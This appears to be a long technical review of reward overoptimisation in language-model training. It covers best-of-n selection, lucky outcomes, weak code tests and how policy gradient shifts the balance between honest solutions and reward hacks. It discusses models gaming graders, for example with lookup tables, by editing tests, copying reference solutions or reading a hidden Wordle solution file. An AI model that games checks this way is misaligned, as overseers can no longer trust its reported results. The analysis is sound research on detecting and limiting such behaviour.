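Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that were current in 2024, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The small model's scores looked close to a bell curve. Starling's had a heavier upper tail than a bell curve, but the diagnostic plots were inconclusive about whether the distribution was truly heavy-tailed. In a more realistic test on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked light-tailed.

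They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring one was about 1.9 points above the average, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that used it in 1% of replies would gain about 0.02 points of average reward while diverging from Llama by 13.35 nats. In Theorem 1, by contrast, a small divergence produces a large gain in reward.

The samples provide little evidence about events much rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The theorems predict that quality should keep rising under selection if tails are light and errors are independent of quality, but other researchers had already measured overoptimisation with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

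Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model under a KL penalty to exploit weaknesses in one of them, the trained model's rewards developed a heavier upper tail. A tail measured on the base model's typical outputs may therefore be lighter than the tail that optimisation reaches.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used several leading open reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model. The problems were mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

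If both sets of scores follow bell curves, this combination makes best-of-n improve at first and eventually fail. Yano and colleagues estimate that wrong answers catch up at roughly

n = exp( (gap in averages)² / (2 × (gap in standard deviations)²) ).

If correct answers score one point higher on average, the turning point is about 270,000 draws when the standard deviations differ by 0.2, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 7 when they differ by 0.5. Small errors in measuring the spread therefore change the result enormously, and the formula also leaves out how common correct answers are. A wide spread among wrong answers can also come from very low scores, which are never selected, so the spread alone doesn't show that most of the highest scores belong to wrong answers.

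### Outcomes that were good by luck

Even when a score is accurate, it can be a poor guide to what will happen next time. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that always earns 1 point and a gamble that earns 10 points 5% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5 points. The base model takes the safe action in 90% of episodes and gambles in 10%. The developer keeps the episodes that reach a threshold score and trains a new model to choose each action as often as it occurs in them.

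| Episodes kept | Share of gambles | Average payoff of kept episodes | Average payoff of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Payoff of at least 1 | 0.6% | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Payoff of at least 2 | 100% | 10 | 0.5 |

The strictest filter keeps the records with the highest scores but produces the worst model. It correctly selects the most likely way to earn at least 2 points, which is to gamble and win. The new model can copy the gambling, but it can't reproduce the wins because they came from luck.

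Reinforcement-learning researchers encountered this problem in systems that learn from recorded episodes. Such a system predicts which action usually preceded a given *return*, the total reward in an episode. The developer then specifies a high return, and the system takes the actions it predicts. The route-share identity applies to these predictions, with actions in place of routes, but an action's chance of reaching the return depends partly on luck in the environment.

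*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three equally common actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 points on average. The third never pays exactly 1. A third of the episodes that paid 1 therefore came from the gamble, so a system conditioned on a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the system already estimates correctly how often each action preceded a return of 1, which is different from how reliably each action produces it.

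They also prove that, with unlimited data, a system can reliably achieve a goal only if selecting the episodes that met the goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. The goal "win the gamble" doesn't meet this condition, because every gamble in the selected episodes succeeds.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups that carry no information about how chance events turned out, then labels every episode with its group's average return. In the gambling task, conditioning on the raw return achieved an average return of −0.02 at best, while ESPER achieved the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, conditioning on the raw return averaged 0.57 and ESPER averaged 0.81.

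Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, put a number on the problem. Let ε be the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α the smallest share of recorded episodes that reach the target return from any starting point, and H the number of steps. The system falls short of the target by at most

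ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

The bound divides by the share of episodes that reach the target, so it weakens as the target gets rarer. In a one-step task with rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1%, the shortfall is at most 0.10 if 1% of episodes reach the target. If only 0.1% do, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. In a deterministic environment, ε is zero, and asking for the best achievable return works if the records include it.

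A lower target often helps, as in the gambling table, but not always. In another of their examples, every episode either succeeds or fails. With ε = 1%, the good action appears in only 1% of the records and succeeds 99% of the time, while the bad action appears in the other 99% and succeeds 1% of the time. Half the successes come from each action, so the system chooses the bad one half the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found essentially the same limits for threshold filtering followed by training, a simpler method that keeps the highest-scoring episodes and imitates them.

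Later researchers kept using the approach. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same identity to tasks with several objectives, and *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) is an attempt at stronger guarantees.

If a language model writes one reply and a fixed program grades it, luck in the environment doesn't affect the score, because the same reply always gets the same score. It does affect the score when an agent works on live websites, plays against an opponent or faces tests with random inputs. A model can also get a high score by guessing. A guess on a yes/no question is right about half the time, and a filter keeps only the correct guesses. Each kept answer would pass again on the same question, but a model that learned to guess would still fail about half of new questions.

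### Telling luck, grading slips and hacks apart

Hacks, lucky outcomes and one-off grading mistakes can all give a behaviour an undeservedly high score, but checking the result again affects each differently.

In the earlier pass/fail example, the base model produces 4% honest solutions, 1% hacks and 95% failures. If the grader also passes 1% of the failures by accident, as an inattentive human rater might, the kept outputs are 67% honest solutions, 17% hacks and 16% accidental passes. If the developer then grades the kept outputs again, with errors independent of the first round, accidental passes drop to 0.2%. Honest solutions and hacks pass both times, so honest solutions still outnumber hacks four to one.

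On a harder task, accidental passes make up much more of what is kept. If 0.04% of outputs are honest solutions and 0.01% are hacks, accidental passes are 95% of the outputs kept after one grading and 17% after two. A developer who saw only that most of the kept outputs were bad might conclude that the model was hacking, when it was mostly failing in the usual ways. Training on those outputs would teach the model little about fooling the grader, because nothing in their content caused the grader's mistake.

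Some grading mistakes recur. If a reward model overrates every reply that contains a certain phrase, grading the reply again gives the same score, and the model being trained can learn to use the phrase. The phrase then works as a hack, and exposing it requires a grader with different weaknesses.

To detect luck, the developer has to rerun the same behaviour under fresh conditions and average the results. A better grader wouldn't help, because the outcome really was good. In the gambling example, repeating a winning gamble 20 times would produce about one more win, while a hack that always fooled the grader would score highly all 20 times.

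## What happens to real quality as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger

True quality could rise, level off or fall as selection gets stronger, depending on the grader's errors. To see which happens in practice, researchers need reliable judgements of thousands of outputs at many strengths of selection. Human judges are too expensive for that, so most experiments use a stand-in for true quality.

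### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in for real quality. This "gold" model picked the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then took a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, used best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning to select for replies that a small reward model scored highly, and tracked the gold score.

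Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

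The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Since KL grows only with the logarithm of n, quality declines slowly as n increases. If quality peaked at n = 100, by the formula it would return to the base model's level at about n = 5 million. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to that level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

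Larger reward models produced better gold scores, and β fell smoothly as they grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every reward model size. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When a larger model, with 6 billion parameters, wrote the replies, selection improved quality less, but quality peaked at almost the same KL.

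Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n before the replies improved, and much more before they got worse. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard two methods optimise. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the small reward model, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty affected the gold score about as much as stopping training early, but they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

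They explain the curves with two versions of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the *regressional* version, selection picks up random error along with quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score. In the *extremal* version, selection reaches replies unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its score is no longer a good guide to quality. They link α mainly to the first version and β mainly to the second, because independent bell-curve errors can't make quality fall. They accept that errors with a different distribution could, as heavy-tailed ones do.

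One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the small reward model scored far higher, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored this wrong answer higher than the right one, so it is an imperfect grader too. Results for single prompts are also much more erratic than the averages plotted in the curves.

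### What later experiments add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why quality rises with the square root of KL. Suppose quality under the base model follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a selection method that moves the model K nats can raise average quality by at most

K/t + tσ²/2.

This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). It applies even to a perfect grader. Best-of-100 with a perfect grader raises quality by about 2.5σ, close to the limit of 2.7σ. The square-root rise therefore doesn't indicate a faulty score.

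They also derive a limit from the amount of training data. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. The derivation assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, but real reward models generalise from one response to another, so the limit may not hold for them.

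The experiment followed the predicted pattern anyway. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The highest quality best-of-n reached grew roughly as √(ln M), though for the smallest reward model ln M fit almost as well. Exponential tilting gave nearly the same results as best-of-n. That agreement doesn't extend to very rare exploits, because an exploit that the base model writes once in a million draws would usually be missing from a pool of 8,192 responses.

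The rise and fall also appears in recent reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on a harder set of questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240. It had declined by step 600, while the score on the rubric in use kept climbing to 72%.

But quality does not always rise and then fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and steady decline. They state that best-of-n always produces one of these for any bounded measure of quality. This is too strong, because quality can also fall, rise and then fall again. Suppose the outputs in the bottom half of the score ranking are good, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are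 bad, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are good, and the rest are bad. A single draw is good 51% of the time, the best of 5 is good 8% of the time, the best of 500 is good 94% of the time, and the best of 100,000 is almost never good.

The four shapes cover every case of best-of-n in which average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. If different routes dominate at successively higher scores, quality can change direction more than once, so a developer who sees quality falling can't assume that it will keep falling or that an earlier peak was the best available.

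As exponential tilting gets stronger, quality stops rising when it is no longer correlated with the score *among the outputs that the tilt currently produces*. Khalaf and colleagues use a condition of this kind to choose the strength of selection.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most theory of best-of-n assumes an accurate grader. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its upper bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a better method has two parts. The first shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The second is proportional to √(n × ε²), where ε² is the grader's average squared error on the base model's outputs. This part grows with n because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, including one that the grader badly overrates.

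For example, suppose the grader is exactly right except on one exploit, which has zero quality but gets the highest possible score of 1. If the base model produces the exploit with probability one in 10,000, the grader's typical error ε, the square root of the average squared error, is only 0.01. But if everything else scores below 1, best-of-10,000 returns the exploit 63% of the time. A small average error on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence about how well the grader works under strong selection.

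Huang and colleagues also ran best-of-8,192 with four reward models on mathematics and science questions, where true quality is whether the answer is right. The table shows the change in accuracy from the base model, Phi-3-Mini, which is small.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
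| Gemma | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Several of these figures are uncertain by four to six points, but only the weakest reward model left accuracy below the base model's. The other three were useful even at n = 8,192, though some may have done better at a smaller n.

### Drawing programs until one passes weak tests

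A developer who samples programs until one passes a weak set of tests is filtering by a threshold, and a stricter set of tests can show which accepted programs are wrong. This is the closest real case to the filter in the original claim.

On a single task, suppose a draw is correct with probability p, and the weak tests accept a fraction T of correct programs and F of incorrect ones. By the route-share identity, the correct share of accepted programs is

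pT / (pT + (1 − p)F),

however many programs the developer draws. If the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones, this share is 96% when p is 87%, 37% when p is 13% and only 4% when p is 1%. False passes, meaning wrong programs that the tests accept, can therefore dominate on hard tasks without any cheating.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduced Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models write more false passes and extended it to CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

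Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a false pass does harm. They used a simple model based on their measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and each attempt at them has an 87% chance of being correct. The other 42% are hard, and the chance is 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The table below shows the results, and its last two columns count a correct program as +1 and a false pass as −1 or −2.

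| Attempts allowed | Correct program | False pass | Nothing passes | Net value, false pass −1 | Net value, false pass −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 0.6% | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Unlimited attempts raise accuracy from 56% to 72% but more than double the number of false passes. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, and if it does twice as much harm, after one. In the experiment itself, when the harm was set at four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. At ten times the benefit, the paper's simple model implies that almost none of the code-writing models should be used at all.

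The net value falls because of the mix of easy and hard tasks described earlier. The share of false passes on each task does not change, but a developer who saw only the falling average might wrongly conclude that more sampling had changed the kind of program that passes.

Stroebl and colleagues read ten false passes and found logical errors, mishandled edge cases and slow code. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off everything after the decimal point. The weak tests missed this because they used only whole numbers. These are bugs in attempts at the real task, unlike a lookup table of expected answers, and a study that counts every false pass as a hack would not separate the two.

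False passes also occur in larger software projects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models to look for wrong code changes among those that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of real software repairs. The researchers turned each input that confirmed a change was wrong into a new test, which gave 493 new tests on 143 tasks. The labels are imperfect. When two of the researchers checked 15 supposed false passes, one agreed with 10 of the labels and the other with 12.

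More tests don't always help. *Verification Trap* (2026) used tests written by a language model to choose among 64 programs, on problems whose prompts contained a false premise. It measured how often the tests led to a wrong program when a correct one was available. For one model, going from 5 tests to 30 left this rate unchanged on one set of exercises and lowered it by only 2.6 points on another. A likely reason is that the tests and the programs shared a misunderstanding, so each new test repeated the mistake of the earlier ones.

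### Three explanations for the same falling curve

When average quality falls under stronger selection, hacks may be replacing honest work. The filter may also be picking honest attempts that the grader overrates by accident. Or the selected outputs may still do the task but lose something the score doesn't measure, such as brevity when the grader rewards detail.

Under best-of-n, average quality depends only on the average quality of outputs at each point in the score ranking. Any two cases with the same averages produce the same curve at every n, whatever kinds of output lie behind them. Suppose average quality is 0.4 in the bottom 90% of the ranking, 0.8 from there up to the top 0.1%, and 0.3 in the top 0.1%. An average of 0.3 at the top could come about in three ways:

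- 70% of the top outputs are worthless hacks and 30% are perfect honest solutions.
- All of them are honest attempts, but 70% have a fatal bug that the grader missed.
- All of them are honest and work, but each is so long-winded that its quality is only 0.3.

| n | Average quality in all three cases | Hack share in the first case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 0.77 | 3% |
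| 100 | 0.75 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 70% |

If there are no hacks elsewhere in the ranking, the hack share in the other two cases is zero throughout. Even a perfect quality rating for every output couldn't distinguish the first case from the second, because both consist of the same mix of perfect and worthless outputs. Telling them apart requires checking how each output got its score. When hacks cause the fall, quality starts to drop while they are still only a few percent of the selected outputs.

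The term "reward hacking" in a paper's title can obscure which of the three cases the paper studies. Khalaf and colleagues define it as any fall in true quality while the score and the KL divergence continue to rise, which fits all three. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots and finds that selection increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too high as n grows. This is direct evidence that errors grow under selection, but an overrated action need not be an exploit.

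*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) also gives direct evidence that honest work can be overrated. It found that reward models for code tend to overrate programs that look right but contain a basic mistake, such as the wrong division operator, ranking them about 31 places too high on average. Such programs could make quality fall under selection even if no model wrote a hack. The tornado reply is harder to classify. It could reflect a stray misjudgement or a lasting weakness that a model could learn to exploit.

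Nobody appears to have published measurements of how each route's share changes over a wide range of n when candidates are selected by the score itself. The closest study is *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), in which a second model chose among several candidates for each step of an agent's work. An AI judge looked for hacks, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, in all 2,300 attempts that passed the final tests. It found 17, of which 9 came from runs with n = 4, 4 from runs with n = 8 and 4 from runs without selection. Hacks were rare and did not become more common. But the study covered a narrow range of n, and the tests that a hack would fool were not used to choose the steps.

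A wider measurement would not need much new theory. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out how best-of-n changes the frequency of any behaviour that can be labelled yes or no. Let U be the fraction of base outputs that score lower than a given output. If ties are negligible, a route R has a share of

P(R) × n × (average of Uⁿ⁻¹ within R).

Researchers could estimate this for every n from one large pool of outputs. Aouad and colleagues already had 8,192 scored responses per prompt, and Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600. Only the top of each pool would need labels. In best-of-100 sampling, the selected response comes from the top 4.5% of the pool 99% of the time, which is about 370 of 8,192 responses.

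Labelling is easier when researchers plant the exploit themselves. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the only way to cheat at Wordle was to find and read a file containing the solution. The researchers varied how well they hid it, from plain view to an encrypted file deep in a maze of folders, and the average hack rate fell at every step. Two of the five models cheated in every run when the file was in plain view and never at any harder level. The same set-up would let an experimenter choose roughly how common the hack is before selection, then raise n and count how often the selected run is a hack.

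## Why training on reward does not keep the base model's proportions

A threshold filter that accepts both honest solutions and hacks preserves the ratio between them, as does the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Real training works towards that ideal in many small steps, each of which samples some outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Each step can shift the ratio slightly, even when both routes earn the same reward.

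### Two equally rewarded routes under three update rules

Suppose a model has one adjustable number, called a *logit*, for each of three outcomes: an honest solution, a hack and a failure. The softmax function turns the logits θ into probabilities:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j).

The log ratio of two probabilities, ln(p_a/p_b), is then θ_a − θ_b. Let r_i be the reward for outcome i and r̄ the model's current average reward.

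Exact conditioning on a pass multiplies the probabilities of both passing routes by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

*Replicator dynamics*, a rule from evolutionary biology, raises each logit at the rate r_i − r̄. The log ratio of two routes' probabilities then changes at the rate r_a − r_b, so it stays constant if they earn the same reward. After training for time t, the model is an exponential tilt of the base model with λ = t. Natural-gradient training follows this rule here because it measures step size by how far the output distribution moves.

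Ordinary policy gradient, the basis of most reinforcement learning on language models, changes the logits in the direction that raises average reward fastest.

1. A small increase in θ_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j.
2. Average reward, Σ p_j r_j, therefore rises at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), and each logit moves in proportion to this.
3. Subtracting one logit's rate from the other's gives the change in the log ratio, p_a(r_a − r̄) − p_b(r_b − r̄).
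4. If both routes earn the same reward r*, this becomes (p_a − p_b)(r* − r̄).

The result is positive whenever route a is the more common of the two and the model's average reward is below r*. Training therefore increases the more common route's lead, even though the grader scores both routes equally. This happens because the extra factor of p_i makes policy gradient updates larger for outcomes the model produces more often.

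In the earlier pass/fail example, the base model produces 4% honest solutions, 1% hacks and 95% failures. The table shows the hack share of passing outputs as training raises the pass rate, both for these starting rates and with the honest and hack rates swapped.

| Pass rate | Replicator dynamics | Policy gradient | Policy gradient, starting rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (start) | 20% | 20% | 80% |
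| 50% | 20% | 6.8% | 93% |
| 90% | 20% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Policy gradient nearly eliminates the hacks in one case and the honest solutions in the other. In 2022, davidad doubted that gradient descent would reproduce the effect of filtering, and in this simple model it doesn't.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this amplification for a model that mixes several fixed behaviors and learns only how often to use each. It also proves that every behavior that earns less than the highest reward eventually disappears. The research group Geodesic gives a shorter proof of the amplification in a post about toy models of training.

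Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general equation in step 3 and conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, with ratios that grow exponentially. With equal rewards, the ratios grow more slowly because the factor r* − r̄ shrinks as the model improves. In the table's example, once nearly all outputs pass, the ratio grows only as the square root of training time, so making it ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much training. A KL penalty also alters the equation, contrary to what Sinha and colleagues say, because it adds a pull back towards the base model.

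Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by how often the model produces it. This cancels the factor of p_i, so each outcome's final probability is proportional to its reward. The method preserves variety among good answers, but it would raise the hack share in the example from 20% to 50%, since hacks and honest solutions earn the same reward.

### Which outputs share a logit

The calculation gave each route a single logit, and a different assumption can reverse the result. In the is_prime example from the beginning, suppose the base model can write a correct program in 1,000 forms, each with probability one in a million, while a single lookup table has probability one in 100,000. A filter would keep about 100 correct programs for every lookup table.

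Now suppose each output has its own logit, and the failures are billions of different, very improbable outputs. Policy gradient then depends on the probabilities of individual outputs, and the lookup table is ten times as common as any one honest program. By the time the model passes half the time, the lookup table makes up about 99.9% of passing outputs, and the honest programs are hardly more common than they were before training.

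A real language model lies somewhere between these extremes. It has no separate logit for each program or route. Training on one correct program also makes similar programs more likely, to a degree that depends on the network. A route's share in the base model therefore isn't enough to predict even which of two tied routes will gain.

An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes close to the case with one logit per route. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", about equally often. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets differed only in their labels.

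The original Gemma model scored 65% on these questions, so training had mostly changed which persona answered without adding any ability. The same pattern appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model and when one persona reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. These results support treating training as a change in how often the model takes each route. They don't show how training amplifies routes that earn equal reward, because Bob earned no reward on A questions.

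### Small steps, full refits and chance

Filtering and retraining can preserve the ratio or amplify it, depending on how far each round of retraining goes. Suppose a developer keeps the passing outputs from the pass/fail example, a fifth of which are hacks, and trains the model to imitate them. If training continues until the model matches the kept outputs exactly, a fifth of its new outputs are hacks. But the first small step of that training raises each passing route's logit in proportion to its current probability, as policy gradient does. If the developer draws fresh outputs after every small step, the model never fully fits any batch, and the more common route's share of passing outputs keeps growing.

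Full refits have a different problem, because a finite batch rarely contains exactly the right proportions. If the developer keeps 100 passing outputs per round and the true hack share is 20%, the share in the batch has a standard deviation of four percentage points. Each round starts from the previous round's share, so the errors accumulate, which population geneticists call *drift*. If both routes always pass and the model copies each batch exactly, only one route remains after about 100 rounds on average. The remaining route is the hack in 20% of cases and honest work in the other 80%. With 10,000 outputs per round, this takes about 10,000 rounds.

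Drift is especially likely to eliminate rare routes. If hacks make up 0.1% of passing outputs and the developer keeps 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the batch contains none. A model that copied the batch exactly would never hack after that. A rare hack can disappear even if it passes more often than honest attempts. Suppose hacks always pass and honest attempts pass 80% of the time, so that each round multiplies the odds of a hack by 1.25. A hack with a single copy in a large batch still dies out about 63% of the time. Real models generalise from their training data, so a route can survive at a low rate without appearing in a batch.

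Policy gradient training amplifies chance differences in which actions are sampled. Geodesic simulated training from a starting point where two equally good actions were equally likely. The exact gradient would keep them tied, but with sampled outputs, whichever action happened to come up more often early on became more likely, was then sampled even more often, and tended to dominate. Runs from the same start ended in very different places, and the spread was wider with small batches and a high learning rate.

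Sinha and colleagues saw something similar on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. They used GRPO, a common training method that compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs. The trained model put most of its probability on one region, despite an added incentive to explore. GRPO makes no reward-driven update when every output in a group earns the same reward, so this source of drift fades as the pass rate approaches 100%. But in a filter-and-retrain loop, drift continues until only one route is left.

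### RL's Razor

Other work seems to show that reinforcement learning stays close to the filtered distribution. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning is biased toward those with a small KL divergence from the original model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At the same level of success on the new task, the models lost much more of their earlier ability with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates answers from an outside source, than with reinforcement learning.

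A small image classifier made the difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning easier to examine. The model saw handwritten digits and was rewarded for answering with any digit of the same parity, so any even digit was correct for a picture of a 4. Supervised training taught the model one arbitrarily chosen correct answer, while reinforcement learning left it free to choose among them. The KL divergence from the original model on the new task predicted how much of an earlier task the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 for the same kind of fit in language models.

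To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own current outputs changed the model less than the two that used a fixed set of outside answers. Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference. One of the two methods that changed the model less sampled answers and trained on the correct ones.

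They also prove that, with a pass/fail reward and under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the distribution closest to the original model among those that always pass and that the model can represent. In the pass/fail example, this distribution keeps four honest solutions for every hack. The calculation in which policy gradient nearly eliminated the hacks gave a different result because the theorem treats training as alternating between two exact operations, filtering the current model's outputs and finding the representable model that best fits the result. These operations are full refits with unlimited samples, not many small steps on the logits.

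The experiments can't settle which description is better for tied routes, because KL divergence differs little between them. In the example, always passing with the original four-to-one ratio gives a divergence of 3.0 nats from the base model, compared with 3.2 for always passing with honest solutions alone and 4.6 with hacks alone. A method could stay much closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does and still lose every hack, or every honest solution.

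RL's Razor gives some support to a weaker form of premise three. For a route with base probability P to take over completely, the model must diverge from the base model by at least ln(1/P) nats, so a preference for small moves favors common routes. But the paper gives no reason to expect the base model's proportions to survive.

### Collapse onto one strategy

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study long runs of reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems. They assign two outputs to the same *strategy* if an update that favours one also favours the other, and if both respond alike to updates from other outputs. On a set of mathematics problems, strategies defined this way largely matched recognisable solution methods. The definition gives a principled way to separate routes, but it does not guarantee that hacks and honest work will count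 as different strategies.

Huang, Xu and Li's main theorem covers GRPO and two related methods. It assumes a small learning rate, long outputs, and model accuracy that stays above zero and below 100%. Under these conditions, training is very likely to put nearly all the probability for a given problem on one strategy. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly in two families of models under five versions of training, two of which penalised movement away from a reference model. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies, since a model needs several to solve varied problems.

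Concentration alone need not reduce accuracy, because the surviving strategy may always solve the problem. The explanation for the drop in accuracy therefore also depends on the claim that different problems need different strategies and that training on some problems removes the strategies needed for others.

They also prove that a penalty of fixed strength can't always prevent concentration. The proof requires the best strategy's reward to exceed the runner-up's by a large enough multiple of the penalty strength. With a gap that large, concentration is the familiar effect of a strong tilt. The proof doesn't apply to strategies with equal rewards.

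### When the hack earns more

Hacks often earn more than honest work because they don't depend on the model's ability. Geodesic models this with a task distribution on which honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, since the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and hacks always earn 1.0. Suppose failures earn nothing. If h, k and f are the probabilities of an honest attempt, a hack and a failure, the general equation for policy gradient gives

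rate of change of ln(k/h) = 0.4hk − f(0.8h − k).

If the model starts with 9% honest attempts, 1% hacks and 90% failures, the rate is about −0.055, so honest attempts become more common relative to hacks even though hacks earn more. This happens because both earn much more than the average output at this stage, and the model produces honest attempts nine times as often.

As failures disappear, the average reward approaches 0.8, so honest attempts no longer score above average, while hacks still do. If hacks are rare by then, they start to gain on honest attempts when failures become about half as common as hacks. The gain is slow at first and speeds up as hacks become more common, and with exact gradients they always become dominant eventually. A developer would see the hack share fall, stay low for a long time and then rise.

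How long the low period lasts depends heavily on the update rule. The table shows how long a model that no longer fails must train before hacks are as common as honest attempts. The time units are arbitrary, so the important comparison is within each column.

| Hack share at the start | Policy gradient | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 11 |
| 1% | 270 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,530 | 35 |

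Under replicator dynamics, making the hack ten times rarer adds a fixed delay of about 12 units of time. Under policy gradient, once hacks are rare, it makes the wait roughly ten times as long. A low starting rate can therefore keep honest work ahead for an entire training run without changing which route would dominate if training continued.

A low starting rate of hacking is less reliable protection when the gradient is estimated from samples. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, some runs ended in hacking even though the exact gradient led to honest work from the same starting point, because a few hacks happened to be sampled early.

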